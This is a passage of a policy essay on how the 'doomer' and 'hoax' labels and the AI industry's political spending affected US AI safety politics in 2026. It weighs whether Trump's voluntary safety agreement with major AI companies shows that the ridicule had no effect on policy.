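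The money seems to have frightened Priestley. A group that can spend $8 million can attack a candidate over ICE, taxes or anything else without calling anyone a doomer. The label might still contribute by marking who is likely to be targeted next. This sorting affects policy if a legislator drops a bill on outside testing because its supporters have become targets.

Politicians who champion AI safety may also gain few votes in return for making an enemy that is very expensive to fight. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI rose in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

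Still, some politicians were not deterred. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused for months, criticised the AI industry's political spending and won his contest for a state Senate seat. Axios concluded from that week's results that challenging the industry was not "politically toxic". Such examples are a skewed sample, because defiant politicians make the news more often than those who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill. A count of legislators who introduced or co-sponsored AI safety bills before and after the campaign against Bores would be better evidence.

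### A "hoax" and an agreement on safety

On 29 September 2026, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump published a safety agreement with AI companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. The agreement covers controls on the most advanced models, monitoring inside each company, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) reports that it counts as "morally binding". According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies set deadlines in early December of 31 December for hiring outside auditors and January for control standards and board reviews.

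Bores's original bill required outside audits, but he removed the requirement during negotiations because AI companies found it especially objectionable. A year later, six companies have promised audits to the president, who says there is nothing to fear.

Labels may determine which camp people belong to but have little influence on policy. Anthropic signed the agreement in the same month that Trump's allies were attacking its chief executive, so the insults did not keep the company out. Someone can also laugh at the idea of robots taking over and, without much contradiction, want an auditor to check whether a model helps people hack into banks.

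But a government gives up very little by publishing a voluntary agreement, so Trump's willingness to do so doesn't show that the ridicule had no effect on policy. Amodei and other executives had asked for a slowdown that month. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms they got as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The labels may have helped to rule out stronger measures, because a president who has called a danger a hoax would look foolish signing a law against it.

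This second reading is plausible, but the labels aren't needed to explain why the commitments are weak. In June, three months before the "hoax" post, Trump had already cut the proposed period of early access to advanced models from 90 days to a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. The name-calling had begun by then, though. David Sacks was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

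The Biden administration is a more useful comparison. It didn't call AI risk a hoax, and it issued an executive order with new safety standards, but the promises it obtained from AI companies were also voluntary, and Congress never turned them into a comprehensive law. American governments of either party seem to find voluntary commitments easiest to get, and companies prefer them to laws.

The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that calling the danger a hoax did not stop the administration from accepting popular, undemanding safety measures. It doesn't show how the word affected the administration's willingness to accept more demanding ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. If it decides not to, the reason could as easily be the companies' lobbying as the labels.

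Internal government records showing that officials rejected a proposal because of who made it would be better evidence. The closest evidence so far is the senior official's remark that Amodei was too "weird" to meet Trump. That is a fairly clear case of someone losing access because of his reputation, but it concerned a meeting, not a rule, and the official didn't say whether people would have formed that opinion without the word "doomer".
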